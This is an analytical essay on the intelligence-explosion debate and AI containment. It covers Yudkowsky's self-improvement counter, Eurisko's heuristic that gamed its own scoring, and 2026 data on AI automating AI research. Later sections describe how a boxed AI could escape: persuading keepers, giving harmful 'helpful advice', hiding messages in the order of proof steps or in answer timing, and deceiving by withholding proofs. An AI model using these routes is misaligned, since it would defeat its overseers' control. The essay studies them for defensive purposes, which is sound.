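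Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart saw far earlier than others what those tools would look like. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, e-mail and hypertext. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a trip through time to see modern software would have helped much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

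Hanson later made a similar point about Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the program Yudkowsky had counted as the first attempt at a seed AI. After Eurisko, Lenat concluded that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they lacked knowledge, so he began Cyc, a long project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson thought that anyone who admired Eurisko should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. Yudkowsky replied that a program can repeat a stored statement without knowing what it says. This is a fair criticism of Cyc, but it does not answer the claim that a mind needs a great deal of content, however that content is stored.

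Hanson also wrote that one competitor is more likely to finish far ahead of the rest when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less likely to when information leaks or when firms buy from one another. He thought that farming and industry had produced much smaller differences between winners and losers than some earlier innovations, mainly because information leaked more easily, and he expected this to help in the future.

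Yudkowsky accepted the conditions on Hanson's list and added several. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He believed that recursivity and cumulative advantage, in which advantages build on earlier ones, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's team used better software to make better software, but its members' brains stayed the same, whereas a seed AI would improve the part that does the thinking. Yudkowsky also rejected farming as a precedent because it set too low a standard. He added that an AI might gain a further advantage by taking over poorly defended computers on the Internet and defending them against other AIs. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

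No mind has yet redesigned itself in the way Yudkowsky imagined, so there is no precedent that could settle this disagreement. Hanson's point about small insights has lost some force, however. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A community of that size could accumulate small insights inside a single company, although its members would sometimes duplicate one another's work and could not do everything in parallel.

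His point about leaks has held up better, but in Burtsev's model, leaks that stop one laboratory from getting far ahead can also push the whole field into self-amplifying growth. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and ideas from the other laboratory add 0.5. Neither could sustain a takeoff alone, but together they could, because their reproduction number is 1.1.

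Some of Hanson's objections apply more strongly to a boxed AI than others do. A boxed AI only needs to outgrow its keepers to defeat them, not the whole world economy. But the box makes it harder for the AI to draw on the outside community whose insights Hanson thought essential. If he was also right about leaks, an escaped AI would meet other systems of similar ability, and its makers would have less reason to assume that the escape was irreversible.

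### Karnofsky's challenge to the Institute's relevance

When he spoke to Jaan Tallinn in May 2011, Holden Karnofsky asked how likely a hard takeoff was to happen as the Singularity Institute (SIAI) envisioned, and "as it would need to in order to make SIAI's work relevant". In the exchange that he and Tallinn edited together, Karnofsky doubted that it would, because he expected people working with computers to surpass unaided people in any field before computers did so alone. That included the study of intelligence, so researchers would probably have much better tools for thinking about AI before anyone built a general one, and those tools would make the Institute's existing work obsolete. He compared that work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

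Tallinn agreed that this might happen but thought that a hard takeoff was still probable enough to prepare for. Karnofsky then pointed out that the Institute's work depended on the advance both being sudden and taking the form of a computer rewriting its own source code. Tallinn thought that form was more likely, because it is easier to build a superintelligent program with the help of its early versions than to write it directly.

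Karnofsky's intuition was the opposite. A program can learn chess by trial and error because its makers know the rules and can simulate the game. He thought that a program learning general intelligence this way would need a perfect simulation of the real world. Without one, its makers would have to tell it which changes to its code were improvements, and he argued that if they understood intelligence well enough to do that, they could probably write the final program themselves. He added that people had written the overwhelming majority of useful superhuman programs, with the machines contributing speed and reliability.

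Events have so far supported each man on a different point. Chan and colleagues describe recent progress in mathematics and coding by models that learn from whether their own attempts succeed, without simulating the whole world. AI research offers similar quick tests, though feedback in fields such as biology may be slower and more expensive. Trial and error has gone further than Karnofsky expected, and in the field that matters most for self-improvement. But he was right that teams of people and computers would come first. Researchers at the leading companies now delegate much of their work to AI systems and still set its overall direction.

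His conclusion about relevance is strongest against the research the Institute was doing, some of which assumed an AI that rewrites its own code. It is weaker against the general worry about an AI's goals, which a slow takeoff would not remove. Yudkowsky had already claimed in his 2008 chapter that technical work to prepare for a sudden jump should leave people better off even if no jump came. Karnofsky doubted this because he thought that people who knew so little about the eventual system could not yet do useful work on it.

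### What researchers measured in 2026

None of the disputants had data on AI systems that improve AI systems. By 2026 some data existed, mostly from the AI companies themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of November, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase. According to Anthropic, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The company found that Claude did no measured part of the work fully autonomously. It also said that it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

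For a more direct measure of speed than shares of work, Pistillo and colleagues cite a November assessment by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that the company's internal AI systems were probably contributing. Doubling the pace of a whole company's research is a large change, but on Burtsev's analysis it could happen well below the threshold for self-amplification.

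The people still involved in the work also limit its speed. Anthropic reports that Claude's working sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so eliminating the wait would make them at most five times faster. If AI does 90 per cent of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the job goes ten times faster, and at 99 per cent it goes a hundred times faster. Removing the last few human steps therefore speeds up the work far more than removing the first few, and companies have a growing incentive to do it.

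Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is yet strong enough to accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Suppose a new model scores one point higher and makes research *x* per cent more productive. On their rough estimates, this eventually makes algorithms about *x* per cent more efficient, and each 1 per cent of efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score. The one-point gain therefore leads to more than one further point if *x* is above about 15.

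Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the index actually raises productivity by about 9 per cent. They found no conclusive evidence of any gain in February 2025. The index has since risen 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times. In the terms of the pile, *k* is a little under 0.6, so one improvement leads to a total of between two and three. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make *k* lower. They also expect the value of each extra point to be rising, so the 9 per cent average may understate the present figure.

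The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the same paper cites another estimate of ten times. Using that estimate and leaving the other inputs unchanged roughly doubles *k* to about 1.2, above the threshold of 1. Faster growth in research effort would lower *k*, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is good evidence that *k* is not enormous, but much weaker evidence about whether it is above 1.

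Cunningham and colleagues also correct Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. There would be no explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, or if some other input ran short. Even if progress did accelerate, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Reducing the computing power used by that stage to zero would double overall efficiency, but the gains would then stop until someone improved the other stage.

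Chan and colleagues are more worried, partly because they consider what happens once AI does all AI research. Chan's coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold but think that newer systems are probably approaching it. Their main measure is *r*, the return to research effort. Once research is fully automated, progress accelerates for as long as *r* is above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, with substantial uncertainty. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

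A rise over a year and a half would count as a slow takeoff by the 2001 definition, at least at first. In the simplest model with a constant *r*, however, each further tenfold increase takes a tenth as long as the one before. The next would take about eight weeks and the one after that less than a week, so the process would end on something like Yudkowsky's timescale. That would require AI developers to complete each new round of improvement in days, although a training run can now take three months. They would also need experiments that do not require ever more computing power as models grow. Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, a takeoff driven by software alone is impossible if experiments do need ever more computing power, and that nobody yet knows whether they do.

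## The 2001 proposal to slow a takeoff from within

Although Yudkowsky forecast a takeoff in weeks or hours, he still proposed an automatic brake, in a part of *Creating Friendly AI* subtitled "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass". A small piece of code would count an AI's improvements to itself and stop further ones if too many happened without supervision. He recommended it for every recursively self-improving system, even one that nobody meant to develop into a general intelligence. His argument for it begins with Eurisko, the program he regarded as the first attempt at a seed AI.

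### What stood between Eurisko and a takeoff

Douglas Lenat conceived the program Eurisko in 1976. Its best-known success came in July 1981, when it designed the fleet that won the American championship of Traveller, a war game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on ships. Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) reported that Lenat left the program running in his office each night and read the results in the morning, encouraging conjectures that looked fruitful and removing mistakes. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) repeats a similar judgement by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wrote in 1987 that Eurisko relied heavily on its user to interpret its output and remove unproductive heuristics.

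Nobody could be sure of these limits when Lenat first switched the program on, because people did not yet know that the AI methods of the day were a dead end. Yudkowsky therefore counted the impossibility of a hard takeoff as the sole safeguard.

He likened the intelligence a seed AI needs for takeoff to the critical mass of a fission bomb. He also compared the uncertainty about Eurisko to the Manhattan Project's fear of igniting the atmosphere, which in his account calculations ruled out only after the first test, and suggested that the two cases were similar both before and after the event. The comparison is weaker after the event, because a proof about the atmosphere also helps physicists judge the next bomb, whereas Eurisko's failure to take off shows only that Eurisko could not. Some people went on worrying about the next such program. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, a discussion on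 LessWrong, one participant was glad that the source code was unpublished and doubted that rebuilding the program would benefit humanity.

Lenat's own account gives better reasons to think that a takeoff was out of reach. Lenat (1983) wrote in *EURISKO* that he had let the program modify its own control code to improve it, but that this had always led to bugs. Eurisko occasionally improved other parts of its code, for example by replacing a slow equality test with a faster one, but most such edits were useless or harmful. Lenat thought that a large program has thousands of pieces in a kind of unstable equilibrium, so a random change is likely to produce an error and unlikely to produce anything new.

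The same paper complicates the claim about a sole safeguard. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created soon had nearly the highest possible score for worth. Lenat's team could not at first see why, but then found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) calls such heuristics parasitic, because they captured the criterion that scored them. The team found this cheating hard to prevent, since the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could reach any safeguard written there. They eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

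So Eurisko did have a restraint, but it protected the scores and would have done little to guide a takeoff. Lenat had also run into the general difficulty that a self-modifying program can modify its own safeguards. This was true even of Eurisko, which understood nothing about safeguards.

### Why the danger can arrive before the safeguards

Yudkowsky thought a takeoff could begin before the AI's makers were ready, because the threshold depended only on the AI's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own source code, not on what they had taught it about Friendliness. If a project planned ten stages of work on its AI's goals and moved the AI to a much faster computer after the third, the AI could cross the threshold with seven stages still to do.

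He expected this mismatch to get worse. In March 2001 the computing power of a single chip was doubling every couple of years, and he thought that building an AI would take less intelligence as computers improved. The required level would start far above human and fall slowly until the most capable research project could meet it. The intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness would stay the same, because that problem requires understanding, which better hardware does not provide. In 2001 he thought that building an AI was the harder task, so anyone who could do it on a desktop computer could probably handle Friendliness as well. Later, Friendliness would become the harder task. With a computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, or a worldwide network a million times as powerful, somebody might even create an AI by accident.

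He was too absolute in writing that the threshold and the work on goals have "no link whatsoever". The people who work on an AI's goals usually also decide when it gets more hardware, so they can delay the hardware until the work on goals is ready. They have less control over the second factor, the AI's skill at rewriting itself, which may jump unexpectedly.

Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that finds itself able to take off holds back while its programmers finish the work on its goals. He paraphrased this as "Slow down and ask for directions", and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout. A mature AI would have to hold back because of its own goals, but he considered making a primitive one hold back an ordinary programming problem, and he described how to solve it.

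### How the improvements counter works

Yudkowsky explained the device with an imaginary program built roughly like Eurisko and called RSIS, short for "recursively self-improving system". The counter goes up by one whenever RSIS creates or improves a heuristic, successfully adjusts a parameter or makes a discovery. On an average day it goes up by 1,000.

In the simplest version, RSIS pages its programmers, saves its state and shuts down if it makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours. It compares the count with the limit after every improvement. Yudkowsky thought an hourly check was not enough, because a program that made full use of a two-gigahertz processor might improve a great deal in an hour. He also reasoned that comparing two numbers takes almost no computing time.

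A more general version has no time window and counts the improvements that nobody has validated. A programmer who has been watching presses a switch to validate everything up to, say, half an hour ago. If the programmers do this at the end of each working day, the count normally stays far below the limit. If RSIS is making 10,000 improvements an hour and they see no reason to stop it, they can keep it running at full speed by validating repeatedly. They can also all go on holiday for two weeks, because only 14,000 improvements would accumulate at the normal rate. A preliminary alert that Yudkowsky suggested at 10,000 would, however, reach them on the tenth day.

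He then decided that an immediate shutdown was too extreme and verged on treating the AI as an enemy. He put a milder step before it, and he added an emergency step after it for AIs of intermediate intelligence.

| Unvalidated improvements | Primitive AI | AI of intermediate intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Special-purpose code stops the AI from pursuing improvements | The AI stops pursuing them because one of its own subgoals tells it to |
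| 51,000 | The code saves the AI's state and shuts it down | The AI does this itself, again because of a subgoal |
| 51,050 | No further step | Special-purpose code shuts the AI down if it is still running |

The gap of 1,000 between the first two steps allows for learning that continues automatically after the AI stops trying to improve. The programmers can also use the halted state for other purposes, such as making coordinated changes while the system is not altering itself.

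Yudkowsky admitted that the counter could fail in several ways. It would miss a takeoff that showed only in the quality of the improvements, because a brilliant redesign and an adjusted parameter each add one to the count. It would also miss an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists an "intelligence-measuring problem" among the intrinsic difficulties of recursive self-improvement. The counter avoids that problem only by counting improvements, which is easier than measuring intelligence. Yudkowsky claimed only that it would provide 90 per cent of the possible benefit for 10 per cent of the effort.

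He also thought that the AI might mistake the counter for a bug and delete it. Eurisko did comparable damage. Lenat reported that once it had discovered atoms, the basic objects of Lisp, the language it ran in, it could wreck its own environment by overwriting data attached to them, and that this was then hard to prevent. Lenat's protected meta-level would be a natural place for the counter.

The switch is another weakness. If the programmers press it every evening out of habit, the counter measures only whether they press it on time. If RSIS started at 1,000 improvements a day and its rate doubled daily, it would make about 46,000 on the sixth day without reaching the limit, and the counter would first stop it on the seventh.

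### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration and come from no forecast. RSIS starts at its normal rate of 1,000 improvements a day, or about 42 an hour, and the rate then doubles every hour. Nobody validates anything. If *r* is the starting rate and *D* the doubling time, the count after a time *t* is

count = (*rD* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*D*) − 1)

With these values, *rD*/ln 2 is about 60, so the count reaches 50,000 after about 9.7 hours, when 2^*t* is about 833. By then RSIS is making nearly ten improvements a second. If the halt fails and the rate keeps doubling, the count reaches 51,000 about one minute and 43 seconds later, and 51,050 about five seconds after that.

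The program has to check after every improvement. If it checked only once an hour in this example, it would find a count of about 30,700 after nine hours and do nothing. By the next check, the count would be about 61,500, well beyond the emergency limit.

Other doubling times give the following results.

| Time for the rate to double | Alert at 10,000 | Halt at 50,000 | Further time to 51,000 if the halt fails |
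|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7 days | 18 days | 4 hours |
| 1 day | 3 days | 5.2 days | 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | 7.4 hours | 9.7 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 1 minute | 13.3 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 1.7 seconds |

When growth is fast, the programmers have about 2.3 doubling times between the alert and the halt, because the count has to grow fivefold. Someone who sets out at the alert and needs an hour to reach the machine will arrive before the halt only if the rate takes at least about 26 minutes to double. Without an early alert, the same person would set out only at 50,000. If the halt then failed, they would arrive before the shutdown at 51,000 with a rate that doubled weekly, but not with one that doubled daily. Lowering the limits helps little. If the rate doubles hourly, a halt at 25,000 would come only one hour sooner than a halt at 50,000.

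But if the halt works, the programmers do not have to be quick, because the halt lasts until they respond. The first premise of the one-trial argument is that past some threshold an AI improves faster than its overseers can respond. That premise is about human delays, which do not affect a counter running on the same processor as the AI. A fast takeoff therefore does not defeat this restraint by speed alone, but it does if the count is a bad measure of what the AI has become or if the AI gets around the code.

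The counter is less useful in a slow takeoff. *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later summary of Yudkowsky's views, says that his main argument would still hold if a takeoff lasted two years. If the rate of improvement doubled every two months during such a takeoff and the programmers validated daily, it would take more than eleven months for one day's improvements to reach 50,000. Anyone who noticed the danger before then would have done so by examining the AI.

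### When the AI can question the counter

Yudkowsky wrote that the simple form of the brake works only while the AI lacks the intelligence and self-awareness to notice that something shut it down for eight hours, or to think, "Hey, self-improvement is switched off! Isn't that a bad thing?" An AI that pursues improvement as a means to its goals will regard an unexplained halt as a fault to repair. Once the AI is capable of noticing the halt, he required its consent, meaning that the halt has to make sense in terms of the AI's own goals.

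In his example, the AI normally assigns a further step of long-term growth a desirability of +1,000. After 50,000 unwatched improvements, it has reason to think that more growth without guidance could make it unFriendly, and the value falls to −100. At 51,000, the value falls to −10,000 and the AI goes into stasis. It does not undo its earlier improvements, because only further ones have become undesirable.

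In a paper on the drives he expected advanced AI systems to have, Omohundro (2008) doubted that anyone could stop or limit self-improvement for long. He thought there were endless ways round internal restrictions "unless they are formulated extremely carefully". He also observed that people can hardly alter their own hardware and do not understand their mental "machine code", yet have invented many techniques for improving themselves at higher levels, such as hypnosis and cognitive behavioural therapy. An AI might similarly go on learning after a counter had frozen its code. Yudkowsky allowed for this by setting the shutdown 1,000 improvements after the halt, but he assumed that the counter would register them.

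The counter stops being effective once the AI can notice it and act on what it notices, which may happen before or after takeoff. In his table of cautious assumptions, Yudkowsky allowed that a system without general intelligence might begin an open-ended build-up of complexity. Takeoff would then come first, and the counter could catch the takeoff. If instead the AI came to understand all its own code before it began to improve rapidly, the counter would already depend on the AI's consent when the danger started.

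Restraints can also fail well before an AI can question them. A heuristic in Eurisko got credit it hadn't earned, without any concept of cheating, and it kept exploiting the scoring system until Lenat's team put some code out of its reach. Yudkowsky reserved the emergency shutdown at 51,050 for AIs that already had the subgoals. He thought programmers could leave it undocumented, provided that an AI that later discovered it would agree that its earlier self had been fallible enough to need it. His scheme therefore has a middle period in which code and the AI's consent support each other. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a similar period, when an AI improves itself haphazardly and its values may drift, before it becomes capable enough to guarantee its own changes and its values freeze. A pause would be most useful during that period, since the programmers could still correct the drift.

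The pause could not last indefinitely. Yudkowsky thought it would lose its purpose at what he called the Bayesian Boundary, the point at which the AI can predict everything its programmers might say. In Bayesian reasoning, an observation changes a belief only if it was not already certain, so the AI would then learn nothing new from hearing them. Rival projects set an earlier limit, because a team that ignored Friendliness could overtake during a long pause. He therefore wanted a controlled ascent to take little time compared with the usual differences in speed between projects. A project that had done most of the work on goals beforehand might manage this, but he conceded that for a commercial project that had done only the minimum, a fast controlled ascent "might simply be impossible".

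## Why any channel to a human counted as a way out

The second premise of the one-trial argument is that a project that cannot slow its AI from within cannot hold it from outside either, because a self-improving AI will become too capable for its box and its keepers to contain. Writers of the period described three ways this could happen. The AI could exploit a flaw in the machine that confines it, persuade a keeper to release it, or give advice that looks useful but does harm when followed. Better engineering can remove flaws, and a stubborn keeper can refuse to open the box, but neither protects against harmful advice, because the makers built the AI so they could use its answers.

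### Vinge's prisoner

Eric Drexler, an American engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, expected superhuman machines fairly soon and thought they would threaten the human position in the world. He argued that people could still use them safely by confining them with rules or physical barriers and examining their results. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described this proposal in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

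Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within a few years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that rate, an hour for the masters is about 114 years for the prisoner. If the masters spent a forty-hour week examining one piece of advice, the prisoner would have more than 4,500 years to prepare the next.

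Vinge used the words "helpful advice" to challenge Drexler's step of examining the results. The masters examine the advice, find it good and follow it, and the prisoner escapes as a side effect. In a revised version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he wrote only that the prisoner would find "a way to escape", which could equally mean escaping without the masters' help.

Vinge also rejected the idea of building rules into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Even if the rules worked, a careful project could still lose to a careless rival.

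In his Extropians post of December 1998, Yudkowsky roughly estimated how far a box would set back a careful group. Programs in Java, which was designed with security in mind, ran about ten times slower than programs in C++. He guessed that running an AI on simulated hardware inside Java would slow it a thousandfold, enough for less scrupulous groups to have an AI ten years earlier. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so the ten-year estimate holds only if computers double in speed every year. If they double every two years, the careful group would be twenty years behind. He expected the AI to slow by a further factor of thousands or millions if security also ruled out spreading the work over a network.

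### What speed gives a mind that has little data

Thinking faster gives a boxed AI more time to consider each message but does not bring it more messages. A keeper who types 40 words a minute produces a word every second and a half. At Vinge's ratio of a million to one, the AI experiences that as one word every 17 days, and an hour of typing gives it 2,400 words to study over 114 years. Experiments on the keeper are also slow. If the keeper takes a minute to answer a question, the AI waits almost two years to learn how the keeper reacted.

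Vinge doubted that speed was enough. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity", and expected a mind whose only advantage was speed to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He thought "strong superhumanity", a difference in kind, was a better guide to the future, but his story of the house uses only the weak kind. The prisoner in it is a human adult who already knows a great deal about houses, masters and what sounds helpful, which a newly built AI would have to learn.

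Colin Hales made a similar objection in July 2002, when the Extropians list was discussing Yudkowsky's role-played tests of persuasion. He wrote that an AI which understood its jailer's beliefs and experience well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed. He expected people to respond by proposing a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or by training the AI on the outside world first and boxing it afterwards. Today's language models come close to that second proposal. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing before anyone confines them, so their keepers cannot assume they are ignorant of people.

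Makers could try to keep an AI ignorant. Drexler explored a version of this in a later report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposing to control what specialised knowledge a problem-solving system receives and retains.

In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argues against the idea that a shortage of data would hold a superintelligence back. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, stars start to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After about a month and a half, people have received some four million bits, which form a single picture. The next picture arrives ten years later. By the third, physicists have worked out most of the laws of motion of another universe, where beings with tentacles are running ours as a simulation. Much later, humanity talks these beings into giving it Internet access, breaks into their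 computers, and pays one of them to mix some vials that arrive by post. The vials produce nanomachines, which humanity uses to escape the simulation.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepted the objection that a finite amount of data can reveal only so much, but replied that the limit is very high. Each new bit can at most halve the probability of the remaining hypotheses, yet 33 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick out one person from the whole population of the Earth.

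He conceded another limit, which helps the keepers more. The AI can learn nothing from a bit about a quantity uncorrelated with it. A film of a falling apple contains evidence about gravity but very little about what would persuade a particular keeper. Even in the story, people start to work out their captors' psychology only after the captors try to teach them a word, and they escape only once they can talk back. The story is therefore a better argument against trusting a narrow conversation than against trusting a box that receives a few pictures and sends nothing.

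The story also assumes a speed difference of about 60 billion to one, since the escape takes three days for the captors and half a billion years for humanity. At Vinge's ratio of a million to one, the escape would take 500 years of the captors' time. Yudkowsky may have meant the extra time to represent a mind that reasons better, not just faster, but then the story assumes the ability it is supposed to make plausible. His theoretical limit comes from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every computable hypothesis and needs infinite computing power. People fall far short of that ideal, but Yudkowsky doesn't estimate in the story how much closer a real machine could get.

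### The machine and its keepers

The list members who discussed containment in December 1998 began with ordinary computer security. Yudkowsky pointed out that Sun had already announced a flaw in Java, its programming language, so even a language built for security was not safe enough "to bet the planet on". Billy Brown, another list member, wrote that nobody had ever achieved containment even for programs written by people. He thought it would be harder for a superintelligence, which would need faster machines and more complex programs.

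Atkins, who had started the discussion, replied with a more specific proposal. A large company that wanted an AI to ruin its rivals would build a secure facility with no connection to the Internet or other computers, and would impose very strict procedures on the staff who dealt with the AI. He thought this should contain the AI, barring "wild physics discoveries" or the kind of plot device found on television.

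His facility addresses much of the worry about software. An AI that breaks out of a Java program gains control of the computer it runs on, but it is still confined to the room if that computer is connected to nothing. Yudkowsky had also raised the possibility of physical tricks. Attackers could already extract secrets from hardened chips by using radiation to cause errors in the chips' arithmetic, and he thought a sufficiently intelligent AI might find useful patterns in low-level physics where people see only chaos. But those attacks act on the chip from outside, and a boxed AI would have to cause the effect from within. Atkins had set new physics aside, and Yudkowsky had no example of it, so this part of the argument depends on how much weight to give unknown physical effects.

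The staff are harder to deal with, because a facility that uses its AI must let someone talk to it. Yudkowsky argued that the human brain devotes a great deal of machinery to persuading others and resisting persuasion. That machinery evolved against human opponents, which he thought left it open to other kinds of attack. The AI would need only one person to make a small opening, which it could then widen by other means. He allowed perhaps a 5 per cent chance of everything going right, and asked whether anyone was that desperate. He did not say where the figure came from, and it seems to be a concession for the sake of argument.

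A year later, another list member reported that his group had found a way around every safeguard against runaway AI it could think of. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that the problem looks worse the smarter you are. He imagined himself guarding a mild transhuman AI with sixteen times a person's processing power and four times his own intelligence, on an isolated computer that could only print text. If he started out determined not to release it, he thought it "might be a fair fight", because he knew enough cognitive science to notice something odd happening to his own mind and could smash the machine with a sledgehammer. The AI would have to change his mind in steps too small for him to notice, until he no longer wanted to destroy it. He thought he would have no chance against what he called a "Power", a mind far beyond the human.

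On this account, whether a channel is a way out depends on how much more capable the AI is than its keeper. The numbers sixteen and four are not based on measurement, but they allow for an AI that is more capable than people and still stays in its box. The defence also relies on a keeper who will destroy the project at the first odd thought, and many organisations would be reluctant to employ such a person.

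In the same post, Yudkowsky said that in real life he would let the AI out immediately, because he was its friend. He thought that anyone self-aware enough to resist the AI would reach the same conclusion by reasoning. At the time, he did not expect a seed AI to become an enemy of humanity, so he saw releasing it as the correct decision. A keeper may therefore open the box without being manipulated, out of a sincere but mistaken belief about the AI.

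By 2001 Yudkowsky had come to regard that mistake as fatal, and thought that an unFriendly transhuman AI was probably a "total loss" even in a basement with a text terminal. A later passage of *Creating Friendly AI* gives this claim some support. In it, he called transhuman intelligence an enormous power in itself, with or without advanced technology, and said that people cannot know what a transhuman could do because they are not transhuman. That ignorance is a good reason not to rely on confinement alone, but it does not make an escape probable.

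### The dilemma of use

The keepers could prevent persuasion and bad advice by removing the terminal. In October 2000, Dan Fabulich explained on the Extropians list why they would not want to remove it. He was answering James Rogers, who believed that makers could keep hard limits on an AI's resources until they had other protections in place, and that the limited AI would still be extraordinarily useful. Rogers hoped to use the early technology and the money it brought in to get people off the planet, and to watch from a very safe distance when someone finally released an unconstrained AI.

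Fabulich replied that nobody could contain an AI much smarter than its captors, because it would eventually convince someone to let it out. He found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up forever while it begged for a little monitored access, perhaps just a web browser. An AI with no means of communicating would be "a giant space heater", he said, and its makers might as well switch it off.

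People benefit from a boxed AI only if its output changes something they do, and any such change is an effect of the AI on the outside world. A box that lets nothing out is therefore safe but useless, and every useful output is a channel. This logic is hard to deny, but it does not follow that every channel would allow an escape. The argument also does not rule out Rogers's plan, which limited the AI's ability rather than its output. An AI too weak to outwit its keepers could have a terminal and still do useful work, though its keepers would have to make sure it stayed weak.

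In a June 2001 discussion on SL4, one member proposed visiting the AI for half an hour without a key to the box, ready to shoot the computer if necessary. Another replied that it is easy to hold an AI forever, but its makers want to let it out if it proves Friendly, so someone has to decide when. He imagined a series of visitors who come away with stock tips, a repaired marriage, a proof of a famous conjecture, spiritual insights, and a cure for schizophrenia. The AI never asks to leave, but the visitors, now rich, grateful or leading a religious movement, ask on its behalf. A system administrator might also walk off with a backup tape.

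In this story, the AI doesn't need strange powers of persuasion. The board, the government and the public also have to resist it, not just one gatekeeper. They can't tell from the visits whether the AI is Friendly or hostile and patient, because both kinds would hand out the same gifts.

### A box that returns only a proof or a yes

The dilemma seems weakest for answers that a machine can check. *Provably safe systems* (2023) accepts that malicious AIs would very likely find any vulnerability that nobody had ruled out by proof. But it argues that a simple program can check a mathematical proof regardless of the aims of the AI that wrote it. Keepers could then use the proof without trusting the AI, which they could not do with a business plan or a drug.

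A valid proof can carry a lot of information besides its theorem. Suppose it contains 100 pairs of steps, and the steps in each pair could come in either order. All 2^100 arrangements are valid, so the AI could use the order to send a hidden message of about 21 letters to anyone who knew the code. It could also influence its readers openly, by choosing which of several methods they learn and reuse. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a LessWrong post, therefore advises that nobody read the proof. Instead, a checker inside the box examines it and sends out only a yes.

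An AI limited to yes-or-no answers can still lie if nothing checks them. If its keepers ask which of two plans is safer, it can name the one that suits it, and twenty such answers let it choose among about a million outcomes. If a yes requires a proof and the checker works properly, the AI cannot get a yes for a false statement, because no valid proof exists. But it can still withhold the proof of a true statement. The post warns that silence may mean the statement is false, the AI failed to find a proof, or it refused to give one. If keepers treat silence as a no, the AI can deceive them about any true statement it chooses.

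The AI can also send information through the timing of its answer. If its keepers can see in which second of an hour a yes-or-no answer arrives, the AI can choose among 3,600 moments. That choice can convey almost twelve bits, while the answer itself conveys at most one. The keepers can close this channel by releasing every answer at the end of the hour.

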